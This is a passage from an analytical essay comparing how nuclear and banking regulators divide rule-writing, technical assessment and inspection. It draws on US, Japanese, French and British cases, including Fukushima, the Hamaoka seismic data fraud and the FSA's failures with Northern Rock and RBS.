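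In its reply, the NRC (2003) called the report seriously inaccurate and misleading. It argued that treating the unissued order as evidence of wrongdoing was unfair, because the staff had merely prepared for a situation that did not arise. The commissioners also correctly pointed out that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion when the staff granted the extra weeks, though some newspapers had accused the agency of knowingly leaving a corroded reactor running. But the finding about cost doesn't depend on whether the staff knew about the corrosion, because they already suspected that the nozzles might be cracked and had set a deadline for that reason.

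The hole at Davis-Besse would probably not have been found sooner if inspection had been separate from rule-writing. The NRC's own task force blamed staff shortages, unfilled resident inspector posts, and a regional office that was busy with plants it considered worse. The inspectors on site did not recognise how serious the corrosion was. A separate inspectorate with the same budget and the same opinion of the plant could easily have made the same mistakes. The decision to relax the deadline is a better argument for separation, because the same staff were responsible for enforcing it. The Inspector General provided some independent scrutiny, but only afterwards.

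### What international standards require

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out its requirements for governments and nuclear regulators in GSR Part 1, last revised in 2016. A government must make its regulator effectively independent in safety decisions and keep it functionally separate from anyone whose interests could unduly influence it. It must give the regulator enough legal authority, staff and money, and must not give it responsibilities that conflict with regulating safety. The regulator's functions include issuing regulations and guides, authorising facilities, reviewing their safety, inspecting them and enforcing the rules. The IAEA thus treats it as normal for one body to write the rules and inspect facilities, but objects to combining regulation with promotion of nuclear power. Governments may divide regulatory work among several authorities if they coordinate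 it.

GSR Part 1 does not bind countries by itself, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety binds its members, including the United States, and requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. The AEC would not have met this requirement, and Japan's regulator did not meet it until 2012. The NRC would have met it formally from its first day, although the Kemeny Commission's findings suggest that formal separation can achieve little in an agency's early years.

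### The changes since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It required the NRC to decide within 18 months whether to license a new reactor and within a year whether an existing one could keep running. It also told the NRC to reconsider the model of radiation risk behind its dose limits, reduce burdens in its inspection programme, and cut staff, though licensing teams could grow. The NRC also had to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order left rules and inspection together but brought some of the AEC's old concerns back into the regulator. During a lapse in federal funding, the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on the order's requirements, according to a notice on its website.

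A second order, signed the same day, directed the Energy Department to authorise new test reactors outside its national laboratories, with a goal of at least three running by July 4, 2026. The department chose eleven projects in August 2025. Test reactors in this programme do not need an NRC licence. If a developer later wants to sell the design commercially, Order 14300 directs the NRC to focus on risks from the new use and not revisit those the Energy Department or the Defense Department has already addressed.

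In 1974, by contrast, the Senate committee extended the regulator's licensing power to certain government demonstration reactors meant to lead to commercial use, so that the regulator would learn about new technology early.

Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC became so cautious that it stopped the industry from building. The order notes that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, while only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The comparison leaves out slower growth in electricity demand and the large cost overruns of the 1970s and 1980s, which would have discouraged utilities under any regulator. The argument for the test programme is better, because many of its reactors are far smaller than a commercial plant, the Energy Department has run its own reactors for decades, and test reactors can provide the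 operating experience that regulators lacked in 1956 and 1971.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the order would compromise the NRC's independence and that the industry would fail if safety stopped being the priority. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause, and the remaining commissioners almost certainly understood that they could be dismissed too. The Energy Department selects the test projects, wants them to succeed and judges whether they are safe, much as the AEC did with the breeder near Detroit. If the NRC cannot reopen those judgments, a mistake made under pressure to meet a deadline could carry over into a commercial licence.

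After the Detroit case, Congress responded by strengthening the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and making its reports public. Order 14300 cuts the committee to the minimum the law requires and directs it to focus on truly novel or noteworthy issues.

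## Nuclear power in Japan and France

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear inspectors worked inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, while a separate commission wrote many of the safety guides. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament put rules, licensing and inspection into one new agency outside that ministry. France already had rules and inspection in one independent authority, which it merged in 2025 with the institute that did its technical assessments. Both countries talked of unifying nuclear safety, but only Japan's reform brought rule-writers and inspectors together.

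### Japan before 2012

Three bodies shared the regulation of nuclear safety in Japan. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a group of five experts in the Cabinet Office, wrote guides on topics such as reactor design and earthquakes. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which opened in 2001, examined licence applications, inspected plants and drafted binding ordinances. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), founded in 2003, ran calculations for NISA and carried out some inspections.

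The Commission also reviewed each licence application after NISA had approved it, which officials called the double check. A chapter of the government investigation's interim report on Fukushima, *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, explains that the Commission wrote its guides for these reviews and that NISA used them in its own examinations. Both bodies therefore judged each application against the same guides. The double check could catch NISA applying a guide badly, but it was a poor way to find errors in the guide itself.

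### The blackout guideline

A station blackout happens when a nuclear plant loses alternating current from the grid and from its own emergency generators. Most of the pumps that cool the fuel stop, leaving operators with batteries and a few steam-driven systems that usually last for some hours. In its design guide, Japan's Commission asked utilities to plan only for a short blackout, which in practice meant 30 minutes or less.

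After the United States adopted a rule on longer blackouts in 1988, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reconsidered the question. In 1993 it concluded that a blackout was unlikely, that Japanese plants could withstand one well enough, and that nobody needed to plan for a long one. After the Fukushima accident, the Diet set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission. Its report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had the power companies write part of its argument for disregarding the danger and leaving its own guide unchanged. The Nuclear Safety Commission did this even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power and was outside the industry ministry.

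The Commission had another chance after a plant in Taiwan suffered a blackout in 2001. The equipment that distributes power around the plant was damaged, so working generators would not have helped. When a commissioner asked about it, a NISA official replied that boiling-water reactors could last about eight hours without power and pressurised-water reactors about five, while Japanese grid failures typically lasted about 30 minutes. The Commission did not pursue the matter, although the reply covered only grid failures and the Taiwanese case had shown that plants could lose power in other ways.

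By 2006, NISA and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level would cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off a response and gave no clear instruction. It held its tsunami reviews in private and kept no records of them. It also accepted, without examining it closely, a method of estimating tsunami heights that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had developed with heavy involvement from the power industry.

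On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid, and a tsunami then flooded the site. Five of the six reactors lost all alternating current, and three of those also lost their batteries. Grid power took more than a week to return. Staff had no manual for such a loss of power and read incomplete diagrams by flashlight. The cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

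In a document for its reform committee, TEPCO (2012) explained that its people thought they could hardly keep calling the plants completely safe if they admitted needing measures against severe accidents. The regulators had a similar problem.

### Why several layers made so little difference

The Diet's investigators, who held more than 900 hours of interviews, concluded that the regulators had become captives of the industry they regulated. They gave several reasons. The companies knew more than the officials did. NISA belonged to a ministry that wanted nuclear power to succeed. Officials also feared lawsuits, because a stricter rule would suggest that the plants they had already approved were unsafe, and a court might then close them.

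The fear of lawsuits is most relevant to the choice between one institution and two, because the case for a separate inspector assumes that the inspector has no stake in the rule. NISA and the Commission had both approved the same reactors, so each stood to lose if someone proved the guide inadequate, and their opinions of it were not independent.

When the bodies disagreed, the less powerful one gave way. In 2006 the Commission began revising its guide on emergency planning to match international standards. NISA objected that the change would worry local residents, which could delay a programme to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The Commission couldn't persuade NISA that the change would protect people, and in effect it shelved the reform. Having separate rule-writers did little good while the inspectors stayed in the industry ministry and acted with its interests in mind.

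*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report of the government's own investigation, describes a panel that JNES convened to prepare Japan's comments on draft IAEA standards. NISA and the Commission both took part. In March 2007 the panel's papers noted that a draft on severe accidents covered earthquakes, floods and fires, while Japanese practice covered only failures that began inside the plant. Japan's comments on the draft didn't mention the difference. Poor communication between the three bodies doesn't explain the omission, because they all had the information.

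A new reactor at the Tomari plant, on the northern island of Hokkaido, gave them another opportunity. NISA had JNES carry out its own risk calculation, compared it with the utility's and declared the utility's accident measures appropriate. The Commission invited four outside experts to a discussion in October 2008, and their recommendations included planning for earthquakes and other external events. A NISA official agreed that this was a big challenge and said the agency would tackle it in the long term. The discussion group never met again. The Commission's chairman, Atsuyuki Suzuki, later told investigators that no new reactors were planned and that everyone was busy checking existing plants against a revised earthquake guide. He added that taking severe accidents seriously in Japan "would have resulted in a monumental task."

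Those earthquake checks were going badly too. The Commission had revised its guide in 2006, and NISA told utilities to assess their existing plants against it. TEPCO promised a final report on Fukushima Daiichi by June 2009, then privately moved the date to January 2016. It did no strengthening work on the three oldest reactors, although its interim calculations showed that they needed a lot. NISA regarded the checks as voluntary and tolerated the delay, so the inspector failed to enforce a rule that the rule-writer had improved.

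The Japanese record includes a bad rule that neither body challenged, a better rule that the inspectors blocked, and a better rule that they didn't enforce. A merger could plausibly help with the last two by putting one set of commissioners in charge of both jobs. It would help much less with the first, the blackout guideline, where rule-writers and inspectors agreed with each other and with the industry.

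### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet passed the law creating a new regulator in June 2012, shortly before its own investigators reported. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September with five commissioners and a secretariat, and took over the work of NISA and the Commission. It was attached to the environment ministry but legally independent in its decisions. The law merged rule-making with inspection and separated both from promotion on the same day. It also barred senior staff, and in principle all other staff, from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, but allowed exceptions for the first five years. The Diet's investigators wanted no exceptions, and warned that renaming organisations and replacing people would not be enough.

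New safety standards for reactors took effect in July 2013, ten months after the NRA opened. Utilities now have to prepare for severe accidents and for much larger earthquakes and tsunamis, and keep enough fuel on site to run emergency generators for seven days. The standards also apply to existing reactors, so an old licence no longer protects an old design. Under the previous system, the Commission had spent years on less ambitious changes. But the NRA was working after a disaster, with nearly every Japanese reactor shut down, so it had reason to move quickly even without the merger.

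In *実用発電用原子炉に係る新規制基準の考え方について* (2016), the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) also explains the reasoning behind its standards to readers without technical training. Staff had revised the document four times by the end of 2022. Someone who disagrees with a standard can at least find the reasoning and know who is responsible for it, which was not true of the blackout guideline.

In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, adding some 400 technical staff and roughly doubling its size. NISA had often lacked the expertise to challenge the utilities and had depended on an outside organisation for much of what it did have, whereas the NRA could now consult its own staff.

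Inspection improved much more slowly. In January 2016 the IAEA sent a team of foreign regulators to review the NRA. They praised Japan for quickly setting up an independent regulator and new standards, but recommended that the government change the law so that the NRA could inspect more effectively. The law prescribed the content and timing of several separate kinds of inspection, and inspectors spent much of their effort carrying these out. They had limited freedom to turn up unannounced, follow a suspicion or concentrate on the most important equipment. The reviewers also wanted the NRA to recruit and train more capable staff.

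The Diet amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020, seven and a half years after the merger. It makes the utilities responsible for checking their own equipment and gives NRA inspectors free access to the plants, their records and their staff. Inspectors now choose what to examine based on risk, and they grade their findings, much as American inspectors do. The NRA could rewrite its standards largely by itself, but merging inspectors with rule-writers did not change the act of parliament that had weakened inspection, or the habits of people who had learned their work under it.

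### The Hamaoka earthquake data

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant stands on the coast southwest of Tokyo, above the zone where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut the plant down in May 2011 at the government's request. In 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart two of the reactors under the new standards, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant could experience.

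Part of the estimate relied on simulated earthquake waves. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the company told the regulator it generated 20 sets of waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average, but that employees actually picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest calculations would average 1,000 units of shaking. An employee who prefers 850 can keep running the simulation, discard the stronger results and end up with 20 waves that average 850. Every wave in the file is a genuine calculation, and nothing in the file shows what the employee discarded.

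In September 2023 the NRA approved the company's estimate of 1,200 gal, a unit of acceleration, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The 2020 inspection reform was already in force, but it mainly concerned what inspectors do at the plants, and this deception was in calculations supporting a licence application. NRA staff could probably have caught it by generating their own waves and comparing the averages. NISA had commissioned that kind of independent calculation for Tomari, and the people who did such work had since joined the NRA.

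According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, a whistleblower reported the case to the NRA in February 2025 through the reactor law's public-interest reporting system. The NRA questioned the company repeatedly from May, and the company confirmed the misconduct in December. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with utilities but kept these quiet, partly to protect the whistleblower. Chubu Electric made the matter public on January 5, 2026. In 2000, by contrast, a former contractor told the industry ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage to its reactors. Officials gave TEPCO information that identified him, and NISA didn't announce the falsification until August 2002.

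Once the case was public, the NRA used all the powers that the 2012 law had brought together. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "a fabrication of screening data" (Adnkronos, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*), and the NRA suspended its review of the reactors. On January 26 its inspectors entered the company's headquarters in Nagoya to examine documents and interview employees (The Star, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud*, 2026).

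Beyond the original falsification, the inspectors found that the fraud had continued after the NRA opened its investigation, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). Someone at the company had also overwritten data, and Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026)). Inspecting headquarters revealed within months what years of reading the company's submissions had not.

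In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers reported impropriety in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It lacked the documents to judge the other 17, according to 张 (2026), *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a Xinhua report in Chinese. Employees had felt pressure from senior management, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu Electric withdrew its restart applications, and ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that the president and the chairperson were leaving. The company submitted an improvement plan on November 26 (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). On December 1, Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case at the most serious of four levels and that a penalty was expected by the end of the year.

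Blaming the merged regulator alone would be unfair, because the practice seems to be older than the merger. The company has admitted that it was choosing favourable data by 2012 at the latest. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who thinks it may have begun after an earthquake in August 2009 shook one Hamaoka reactor beyond its design limits. If so, NISA was the regulator at the time.

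Japanese utilities review the safety of each reactor every ten years, and NISA used to evaluate the risk calculations in these reviews with help from outside experts. After the TEPCO scandal, NISA made the reviews compulsory but stopped evaluating the calculations. It first tried the new approach at Hamaoka in March 2005, when eight inspectors checked that the utility had procedures for its review and was following them. One adviser to NISA later said that staff had been preoccupied with restoring the credibility of regulation after the falsified records. They chose to check procedures more closely, but a dishonest company can keep its procedures in order fairly easily.

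The Hamaoka case doesn't clearly show whether one body should both set standards and inspect. NRA staff pursued the tip even though they had approved the figure and so had a reason not to reopen it. But the company had lied to them, which made their mistake unusually easy to admit. The NRA would find it harder to admit a fault in its own standards.

### France's separate experts

France has more than 50 power reactors, all run by the state-owned company EDF. In 2006 parliament made the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) an independent authority under five commissioners. ASN wrote detailed technical rules, inspected plants and could order a reactor to shut down. Ministers still issued the general regulations and decided whether to permit new plants, on ASN's advice. Standard-setting and inspection were therefore largely in the same institution.

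The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did the technical assessment, separately from ASN. The government created IRSN in 2002, partly from an institute inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which develops nuclear technology. By the early 2020s IRSN had around 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as ASN, and ran its own laboratories and experiments.

When EDF wanted to change how it operated a reactor, it sent its safety case to ASN, which put questions to IRSN. IRSN's engineers checked the case, often using their own computer models, and gave ASN a written opinion. On major questions ASN also consulted standing groups of outside experts. ASN then made the decision and could depart from IRSN's advice. A 2015 law required IRSN to publish the opinions it gave to public authorities, so anyone could compare its recommendations with ASN's orders and ask ASN to explain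 any difference.

This is close to the arrangement in which one body reports a fault and another must act on it. IRSN couldn't compel action, but a published warning is harder to suppress than an internal draft like the shelved order at Davis-Besse.

### The merger

In February 2023 a council chaired by President Emmanuel Macron decided to break up IRSN and move most of it into ASN. The government tried to do this by amending a pending bill on faster nuclear construction, without an impact study and with little consultation. IRSN staff went on strike, and in March the National Assembly voted to keep the two bodies separate. In July the parliamentary office that advises on science and technology recommended a single independent authority. The government introduced a new bill in December, which passed its first reading in the Assembly by one vote. The law of May 21, 2024 created the Autorité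 de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which opened on January 1, 2025. IRSN's defence experts went to the defence ministry, and part of its radiation-monitoring business went to the Atomic Energy Commission.

The government's case was mainly about workload. Macron had announced six new reactors in 2022 and asked for studies of eight more, EDF wanted to run its old reactors for longer, and start-ups were proposing small reactors of unfamiliar design. Ministers argued that a single institution would spend less time passing files back and forth, compete better for scarce engineers and give consistent information in an accident. ASN's chairman supported them. Ministers could also point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to Japan, where the regulator employs many of its own experts.

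Opponents answered that experts should reach their conclusions before anyone considers convenience. An engineer whose director also has to deliver a decision on time may soften a finding without being told to. IRSN's unions, many scientists and the association of local information committees, which follow nuclear sites for residents, feared that published opinions would become internal drafts. They also expected the reorganisation to take up staff time as the workload peaked, and worried that experienced people would leave, possibly for EDF, which was recruiting for the same programme. Germany's regulators rely on a separate technical organisation, so a merged body isn't the only modern arrangement.

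A merger can cut the time a file spends waiting between institutions, but not the time an engineer needs to check a calculation, and checking is the part that makes a decision safer. The government's argument about speed also deserves some suspicion because of the government's aims. Under its official title, the law reorganises nuclear safety to meet the challenge of relaunching the industry. ASNR has no duty to promote nuclear power, but the government redesigned it to suit a construction programme, and its officials know that. The government's argument for having one voice in an emergency is stronger. During the Fukushima accident, people in the prime minister's office received conflicting advice from several bodies and lost confidence in all of them.

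Parliament responded to the objection about independence by separating staff within ASNR. The law distinguishes those who carry out an assessment from those who prepare the decision, and leaves much of the detail, including when assessments are published, to ASNR's internal rules. Both groups now answer to the same chairman and five commissioners, whose priorities will affect both. Internal rules are also easier to change than a separate institution is to abolish, and the French government needed two attempts to abolish the separate one.

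ASNR had been running for less than two years by December 2026, and most of the decisions that prompted the merger were still ahead. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that in November it opened a facility at Cadarache, in southern France, for studying passive safety systems, which work without active equipment such as pumps and which many small reactors depend on. That counts somewhat against the fear that research would decline under a regulator, though the project almost certainly began under IRSN. ASNR's *Dans le cadre de la préparation du 6e PNGMDR* says that the authority also issued six opinions on radioactive waste in September and October. These are the authority's own positions, whereas critics feared that readers would no longer see the experts' assessments behind such positions when the two differ.

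### What each country merged

| Task | Japan before 2012 | Japan since 2014 | France before 2025 | France since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety rules | Nuclear Safety Commission and NISA | NRA | ASN | ASNR |
| Technical assessment | JNES, for NISA | NRA | IRSN | ASNR |
| Inspection | NISA, with JNES | NRA | ASN | ASNR |
| Promotion in the same ministry as the inspectors | Yes | No | No | No |

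The French merger provides no evidence on whether to combine rule-making with inspection, because ASN already did both. It instead brought the people who establish the facts into the same institution as the people who decide. Japan made the same change when it absorbed JNES into its nuclear regulator in 2014, and this attracted far less protest, probably because JNES had less independence to lose. JNES worked mainly on the questions that NISA gave it. Its risk calculation for Tomari helped NISA to endorse a plan that left out earthquakes, and nothing in that arrangement encouraged JNES to object publicly. IRSN, by contrast, was bigger than the authority it advised, chose much of its own research and published its disagreements.

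Japan's reform is the better test of joining rules with inspection, but the government also took the regulator out of the industry ministry, changed its leaders, doubled its technical staff and rewrote the standards within about two years. Any of these changes could explain most of the improvement in the rules. The merger should have helped inspection most, but the key inspection law came in 2017, after foreign reviewers had asked for it.

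France may allow a cleaner comparison. In 2023 EDF applied to build two reactors at Penly, in Normandy. ASN and IRSN began examining the application, and ASNR took over when it replaced them in January 2025. The assessments published before and after that change concern the same design and the same company, so readers can check whether ASNR finds fault as readily as its predecessors did.

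## Banks in Britain and the euro area

Britain and the euro area have organised bank regulation in opposite ways. From 1997 Britain merged nine financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which both wrote rules for banks and checked whether banks followed them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which has overseen the euro area's largest banks since 2014, checks them against rules that other institutions write. Regulators call this checking supervision. It is a form of inspection, because supervisors read a bank's figures, question its managers and visit its offices, but it relies more on judgment than a check of reactor equipment does.

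### Nine regulators become one

Before 1997 the Bank of England supervised British banks, a government department supervised insurers, and self-regulatory organisations, somewhat like FINRA in the United States, wrote and enforced rules for investment firms. The Bank's reputation as a supervisor suffered when it had to close the fraudulent Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991, and again when Barings collapsed in 1995. The divisions between regulators also no longer matched the industry, because one group could own a bank, an insurer and a stockbroker, and answer to a different regulator for each.

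The new Labour government announced the merger on May 20, 1997. According to the Financial Services Authority's *History*, the FSA took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in June 1998 and most of the other bodies' work in December 2001. In *UK Case Study*, a paper for the G20 group of large economies, the government said that a single regulator could share staff and information and spare firms from dealing with several agencies, and that it would find it harder to avoid responsibility. The FSA could write detailed, binding rules without going back to Parliament and charged the firms it regulated for its costs.

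The same paper argues that an institution works better with a single objective, because it can concentrate on it and outsiders can tell whether it has succeeded. Parliament gave the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. The FSA also had to take account of Britain's competitive position, though the law ranked this below the four objectives.

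The FSA did both prudential regulation, which deals with whether a firm is financially sound, and conduct regulation, which deals with how it treats customers and behaves in markets. Taylor, in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, calls the FSA "practically unique" among regulators in industrialised countries for the range of businesses it covered and for doing both. The integrated regulators in Scandinavia did only prudential regulation.

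The FSA didn't write every rule it enforced. Its rules on the minimum capital a bank must hold to absorb losses came from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, by way of European law. There was no international standard yet for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when lenders want their money back, so the FSA could set its own.

### Northern Rock

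Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets rather than on savers' deposits. When the markets stopped lending in August 2007, it could not replace the money. From September 14, savers queued to withdraw their deposits in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) put most of the blame on the bank's directors, but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

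The FSA's internal auditors largely agreed. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports their figures. Between January 2005 and August 9, 2007, supervisors held eight regular meetings with Northern Rock, none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the 2007 part of that period alone. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers supervised Northern Rock, and three heads of department were responsible for it in turn. Supervisors didn't have to include any developed financial analysis in their papers for the FSA's risk panels, so the panels could not see how unusual the bank's funding was.

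The FSA published a summary of the audit in March 2008 and announced more staff, better training and closer attention to liquidity. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* reproduces the announcement, in which the FSA's board said that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. This is plausible, though it sounds self-serving. The FSA's liquidity rules did little to discourage Northern Rock's way of borrowing, and more frequent visits would have helped only if a supervisor had been willing to demand more than the rules required.

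### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a far larger bank, with 226,400 employees and operations in more than 50 countries. In October 2007 it led a group of banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The inspection before the purchase had produced only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of private information. A year after the purchase, the British government had to put £45.5 billion into RBS to stop it from collapsing.

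The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) examines the FSA's own work as well as the bank's. In January 2005 the team supervising RBS had seven people. In 2007 the FSA merged it with the Barclays team, and by October, the month the ABN AMRO purchase went through, the staff assigned to RBS amounted to four and a half people. One person covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA did not fill the post until April 2008.

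From 2005 until the rescue, the team held 119 regular meetings with RBS, while the average for the five largest banks was 204. But including other meetings, RBS had 511 and the average was 472, so a shortage of meetings can't explain much. The bigger problem was that supervisors mostly checked that the bank had systems for controlling risk and left the judgment of the risks to its managers. They considered capping RBS's commercial lending in 2005, then decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank. The FSA also gave well-run and cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. RBS received one, and the number of issues the FSA asked it to deal with fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007.

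The reviewers found that Northern Rock's supervisors fell short of the FSA's own standards. They found that RBS's supervisors, with one notable exception, did what the FSA expected of them, and that the FSA's approach was at fault. An outside inspectorate that checked supervisors' work against the FSA's procedures would have criticised the supervision of Northern Rock but probably approved that of RBS.

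The FSA's regulation of liquidity is the best evidence on whether a combined body corrects its own rules. Its test for the big retail banks covered their sterling business, and the test's limitations were well known. RBS depended heavily on short-term borrowing in other currencies. The FSA's handbook advised supervisors to consider monitoring that risk separately, but for most of the period they didn't. Rule-writers and supervisors worked in the same building, and the FSA could change the test itself, but it didn't begin to reform it until 2007. This seems to count against the argument that inspectors' knowledge spreads easily within one institution. But the reviewers' explanation is that senior people didn't regard liquidity as urgent, which better communication would not have fixed.

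The FSA's board discussed 61 major topics between January 2006 and July 2007, and only one concerned the soundness of banks. The board was busy with the treatment of customers after several scandals over pensions and mortgages. Such problems draw complaints from customers, whereas a bank with too little capital can look healthy until the week it fails.

Politicians also pressed for lighter supervision. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that year about heavy-handed supervision, the FSA's chairman replied that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA had no legal duty to promote finance, and the law ranked competitiveness below its main objectives, but that ranking did little to protect it from ministers who wanted the City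 of London to grow.

### The Turner Review

Adair Turner became the FSA's chairman in September 2008 and published *The Turner Review* in March 2009. He traced the FSA's approach to a belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks better than a regulator can. The FSA therefore looked at banks one at a time and rarely questioned their business models. Much of its prudential effort went into Basel II, a new capital standard that did little about the trading risks and cash shortages that brought the banks down.

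Turner doubted that rearranging regulators would solve this. Spain's central bank supervised banks, Canada had a separate prudential regulator, and in early 2009 both countries seemed to have come through fairly well. American supervisors had more than 30 people permanently inside a bank the size of Citibank, but American banks still failed. Turner concluded that countries' success was not correlated with the structure or style of their supervision. The doubt has grown since then, because Spain needed about €41 billion of European loans to rescue its banks in 2012 and 2013.

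Turner's argument about combining prudential and conduct work was more balanced. A bank that pushes unaffordable mortgages harms both its customers and itself, so a single supervisor of both should notice the problem sooner. But conduct problems are more visible and can draw attention away from prudential ones, especially in good times. He suggested reorganising the FSA internally to prevent this. The board agreed in 2009 that separate sub-boards for the two subjects were desirable, but put off radical change until after the general election.

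### The split of 2013

The government that took office in 2010 decided to abolish the FSA instead. On April 1, 2013, two bodies replaced it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, and oversees the soundness of the smaller firms that the PRA doesn't cover. A committee of the Bank watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, a job that nobody had clearly held before the crisis.

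Each of the FSA's successors writes rules in its own field, supervises firms against them and can punish breaches. The split therefore replaced one combined body with two. No one seriously proposed separating rules from inspection by putting the FSA's rule-writers in one institution and its supervisors in another.

The improvements in bank supervision that are easiest to measure came before the split, when the FSA still did both prudential and conduct work. By June 2011 it had 23 people supervising RBS and had raised the number of its risk specialists from 87 to 253. More than 50 people took part in an assessment of RBS that ended in March 2011.

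The Basel Committee's higher capital requirements probably did more for the banks' safety than either the staffing or the split. Under the committee's new standard, Basel III, a bank like RBS is expected to hold the best-quality capital equal to at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal times. The FSA's reviewers estimated that by the same measure RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007, and that under the new rules it could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO.

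The split might have helped keep attention on banks' soundness through a long calm, as Turner hoped, because one regulator would have no other responsibility. This is hard to check. Large British banks kept lending through the 2020 pandemic, but they had far more capital than in 2007, and the government guaranteed many of the loans.

A narrower remit doesn't ensure that supervisors catch serious problems. The FCA specialises in conduct, yet it missed a serious conduct problem at London Capital & Finance, a firm it had authorised. The firm sold about £237 million of risky bonds to some 11,600 people and collapsed in January 2019. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated for the government and found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. The bonds were outside the FCA's remit, and its staff had concentrated on the small part of the business inside it, although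 outsiders had been warning them since 2015.

When Parliament replaced the FSA with two successors, it dropped the duty to consider competitiveness. In 2023 it gave both successors a secondary objective to help Britain's economy grow and compete internationally. This objective ranks below their main objectives, but it is a stronger duty than the one the FSA had.

### The payments regulator

Britain has since begun merging regulators again. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which opened in 2015, oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the PSR and give its work to the FCA. Linklaters' *UK confirms closure of Payment Systems Regulator* attributes the decision to complaints from payments firms that they had to deal with too many regulators. That was also one of the arguments for creating the FSA. The Treasury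 opened a consultation on September 8, 2025, and listed supporting growth as the first aim of the new framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government consults on consolidating payment regulator into FCA* (2025).

On April 21, 2026, the Treasury confirmed that it would go ahead with merging the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The merger needs an act of Parliament, and A&O Shearman's *HMT consultation response on consolidating the UK PSR within the UK FCA* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still considering different ways to draft it. Both regulators set requirements and check compliance, so the merger will keep those two functions together. The harder problem is that the FCA will have to divide its attention between the PSR's task of promoting competition in payments and all its other work.

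### Who writes the rules for euro-area banks

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, pass the main laws on how much capital banks need. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an agency that opened in 2011, drafts the detailed technical standards, and the European Commission adopts them. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest euro-area banks, with help from national supervisors.

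The EU kept rule-making away from the ECB partly because EU banking laws apply in every member state, while the ECB supervises mainly in countries that use the euro. If the ECB wrote the rules, it would either legislate for countries it doesn't supervise or split the common market in banking. The EU's treaty also allows governments to give the ECB only "specific tasks" in supervision.

### The dispute over bad loans

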